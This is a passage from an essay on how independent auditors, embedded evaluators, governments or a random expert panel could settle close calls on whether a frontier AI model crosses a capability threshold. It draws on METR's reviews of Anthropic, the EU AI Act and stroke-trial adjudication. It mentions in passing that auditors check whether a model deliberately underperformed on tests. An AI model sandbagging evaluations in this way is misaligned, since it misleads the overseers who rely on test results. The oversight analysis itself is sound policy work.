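In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible for now.

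Level 1 is too weak for most borderline calls. Its auditors rely largely on the company's account of its practices, and they can miss an ability that appears only with better elicitation, which is often what makes a call close. Level 2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests, check whether the model deliberately underperformed, and can catch cherry-picked results. They also interview staff, so they could have spoken to the 11 Anthropic employees whom the company did not contact again after its survey.

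The access rules would also make it harder to hide an unwelcome result. Auditors would work on company premises, on monitored devices or in secure test environments that stop the company from watching the tests and preparing for them. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an adverse inference, which roughly means they would assume the missing evidence is unfavourable. That is reasonable in a close case, because a developer with a reassuring result would normally want to show it. A company that disagreed could go to arbitration.

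Audit conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. For example, a finding that a model was below a threshold might apply only to a specific version of the model with specific tools, and a major update would trigger a new review.

Even at level 4, the auditor reports its findings and someone else makes the decision. Arbitration would cover disputes about the audit, not whether a model is above or below a threshold. The proposal would therefore provide much better evidence for adjudication but would not establish an adjudicator. Some of its contributors work for organizations that could gain from greater demand for audits, such as Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions.

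### METR's terms

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can lose its independence even if its fee doesn't depend on the result, because it may fear losing future work or access. METR has mostly addressed the financial risk. It says it relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. That would pay for about 70 level 2 audits at $1 million each, although METR has many other uses for the money.

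METR accepts free tokens from the companies. In its autumn study of Anthropic, it used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Free tokens make METR less dependent on a company than a fee would. Its more serious dependence is on access, which a company grants voluntarily and could decline to renew.

Anthropic has given METR substantial access since at least 2025. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk that October, it read the unredacted report and a draft internal critique of it, and interviewed key employees. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it also used four criteria to assess whether Anthropic's redactions were appropriate.

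The terms of publication were less generous, because Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review of its February risk report. Anthropic allowed METR to publish sharp criticism, so it evidently did not block every unfavourable review. But a veto makes published reviews hard to interpret, because readers can't know whether a harsher one exists.

Companies had a different kind of control over a pilot that METR ran at about the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any participant could have withdrawn partway through, for any reason. METR sent participants a draft a week before publication as a notice, not a request for approval, but they could remove any non-public information about themselves. Some of the details they removed supported METR's key claims, and METR told readers about a removal only when it considered the missing material highly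 relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Under new terms for its November reports, METR had the right to disclose redactions, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could still redact anything that was not already public.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced better terms in October 2026 for a separate project. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the six received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications and can ask them to remove only narrow kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe what it removed and say whether it thinks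 the removal was justified.

METR is so far the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier. Evaluators in a middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement for embedded evaluators.

These terms did not cover the November reports, since Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described that work as separate in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. If the terms had applied, it is unclear how much Anthropic could have redacted. A forecast of future models' scores is neither customer data nor an architectural detail, but UA.News may not have listed every category of information that can be redacted. The first dispute over a redaction should show how narrow the categories are.

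Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR's researchers are there because Anthropic invited them. People who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His company sells security services, and he was commenting on an announcement rather than results, but the worry is reasonable. Still, METR's autumn study took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, so six people working full-time for a year could do roughly ten times as much.

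### Government reviewers

Unlike METR, governments can compel a company to cooperate. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. Exceptions include cases where a model is no riskier than one already assessed or where the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but leaves open what that means in practice. The company still decides what the results imply.

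The European Commission has stronger powers, which come closest to a binding outside verdict. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its task is to enforce the AI Act and investigate systemic risk, so it would not rule on a company's own capability threshold. But it could restrict a model that the developer had placed below a threshold, and the developer's determination would then have little effect.

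UA.News reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. The US government also has a review process under Executive Order 14409, but it has not published the criteria. Critics have complained that developers don't reveal which results would change their verdicts, and the same complaint applies to the government. Officials could treat two similar models differently, and outsiders would be unable to show it.

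State review replaces some of the company's discretion with the state's. Officials have to interpret the same noisy scores, and their legal standards can be as vague as a company's safety framework. Unlike the company, they don't earn money from the model, but their government may want its own companies to stay ahead or want to use the model itself, and it may also fear blame for a disaster. These motives don't all favour the same verdict, which is some improvement on a developer's financial interest in finding that its model is below the threshold.

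Publishing the reasons for decisions and allowing appeals would limit this discretion. A company can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's courts, but a member of the public who thought the Commission had been too lenient would find it much harder to bring a case.

### How a panel could decide a close call

Suppose the developer in the invented example, with its test of 100 tasks and threshold of 50%, agrees to accept the verdict of a five-member panel. An independent body draws the members at random from a pool of experts and pays them from a common fund, much as in the Gujarat reform.

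A case goes to the panel automatically if its score is from 42 to 58, the range in which the developer's decision rule can't settle it, or if two important tests conflict. An outside tester or a group of the developer's own evaluators can also refer a case, for instance because they dispute the wording of the threshold. If only the developer could refer cases, a company that wanted to answer "below" would not describe the case as close.

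The panel settles what the threshold means before it sees any scores. Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and the panel could likewise rule against the developer when two readings of the threshold are equally defensible. This would give developers a reason to write clearly, whereas under SB 53 a vague promise is easier to defend than a precise one. The panel's interpretation would also apply to later models until the developer changed the text.

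The panel members then receive every result, including those from test set-ups the developer abandoned, along with the model's transcripts and the scores of earlier versions. One team of the developer's staff writes the best case that the model is above the capability threshold, and another the best case that it is below. The panel can order new tests and interview employees in private. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may not speak candidly to reviewers because they fear retaliation or benefit financially when the company releases a model.

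The panel does not need to know the planned release date, the expected sales or the developer's provisional verdict, and these are easy to hide. The developer's name is harder to hide because only a few companies make such models, and the transcripts may show which one it is. To judge the elicitation, members may also need to know how a particular model works.

Panel members who know what the threshold is for can't be shielded from the consequences, but they can leave the weighing of those consequences to someone else. Each member estimates the probability that the model is over the threshold, and a cut-off fixed in advance turns the estimates into a verdict. Suppose five members give estimates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 40% and 60%. If they voted on whether a crossing was more likely than not, "below" would win by four votes to one. With society's cut-off of 9% from the earlier example, every member's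 estimate leads to "above", so the question put to the panel can matter more than who sits on it.

The panel has 30 days to decide, and the developer must apply the threshold's safeguards until it does. Without these interim safeguards, a developer would gain from every delay. OpenAI worked under a comparable restriction for the 25 days before its formal finding on Astra.

At the end, the panel publishes all five estimates with each member's reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A range from 10% to 60% is more informative than the word "above" alone. If later tests settle the question, the public can see which members judged well.

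### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have used a similar process for years. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual procedure. A doctor at the local hospital first decides, for example, whether a patient has had a stroke, and then sends brain scans and other records to a central team of experts. Their assessment normally replaces the local one in the analysis. However, according to the review, trials often adopt such procedures without strong evidence that they help.

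*Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* re-examined a trial in which 4,881 patients took aspirin with either clopidogrel or a placebo after a minor stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Independent adjudication did not substantially change the estimated treatment effects. The researchers concluded that it may add nothing clinically meaningful when local doctors are well trained and do not know which treatment a patient received.

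An example shows why that last condition is important. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients on a drug have a stroke, compared with 150 of 1,000 on a placebo. If local doctors miss 20% of the strokes in each group, they record 80 and 120. The ratio is still two to three, so the drug's estimated relative benefit is correct despite the 50 missed strokes. But if the doctors know who took the drug and hope that it works, they might miss 30% of the strokes in that group. The counts would then be 70 and 120, and the drug would look better than it is.

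An AI developer's evaluators know whose model they are testing and usually what depends on the result, like doctors in a trial who know which patients took the drug. A capability determination is also a single case, with no comparison group to cancel out errors. Adjudication could therefore help more with AI than it did in the stroke trial, although nobody appears to have tested this.

The trial also suggests a cheaper remedy. Where people grade a model's answers, as in the trials of laboratory protocols, a developer could avoid telling the graders which model had helped and what score would cross the threshold. This might reduce the need for a panel, though it would not prevent biased choices about elicitation or wording.

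A panel could make verdicts worse. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* points out that central assessors improve a trial only if they misclassify fewer cases than local ones, and that researchers often don't know which group makes fewer mistakes. A developer's staff have usually spent much longer with the model than any outsider, so even with a slight bias they might judge it more accurately than a neutral panel that misunderstood it.

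### Delay, secrecy and disagreement

Outside review has so far been slow. METR published its review of the August risk report 12 weeks after the report came out, days before Anthropic changed its verdict. A 30-day panel would need its contracts, security checks and access in place before a close case arose. Embedded evaluators could help because they can read the evidence as the company produces it.

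Confidential information can leak from reviewers as well as from companies. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. The count does not show how often reviews lead to leaks, because there is no total to compare it with. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

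These risks call for strict security, such as keeping the evidence on company premises, but they don't justify refusing a panel altogether, because its members can read material without publishing it.

Qualified people are scarce, and many own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A specialist auditor would also find it hard to avoid relying on a few clients. Some professions treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. An auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% of its fees from each, and there may not be many more than six frontier developers. A common fund would solve this problem, but the field would still be small. METR, for example, advises the European AI Office under a paid contract and lists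 the UK's AISI among its supporters, so a mistake in its methods could affect several reviewers at once.

Experts with no financial stake can still disagree, as METR's researchers have about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff. If each member of a five-person panel had a 60% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 68% of the time. The improvement would be smaller if the members had read the same reports and trained in the same few organizations. The panel would still get many close cases wrong, but it would have less reason to err toward placing a model below the capability threshold, because it would have no release of its own at stake.
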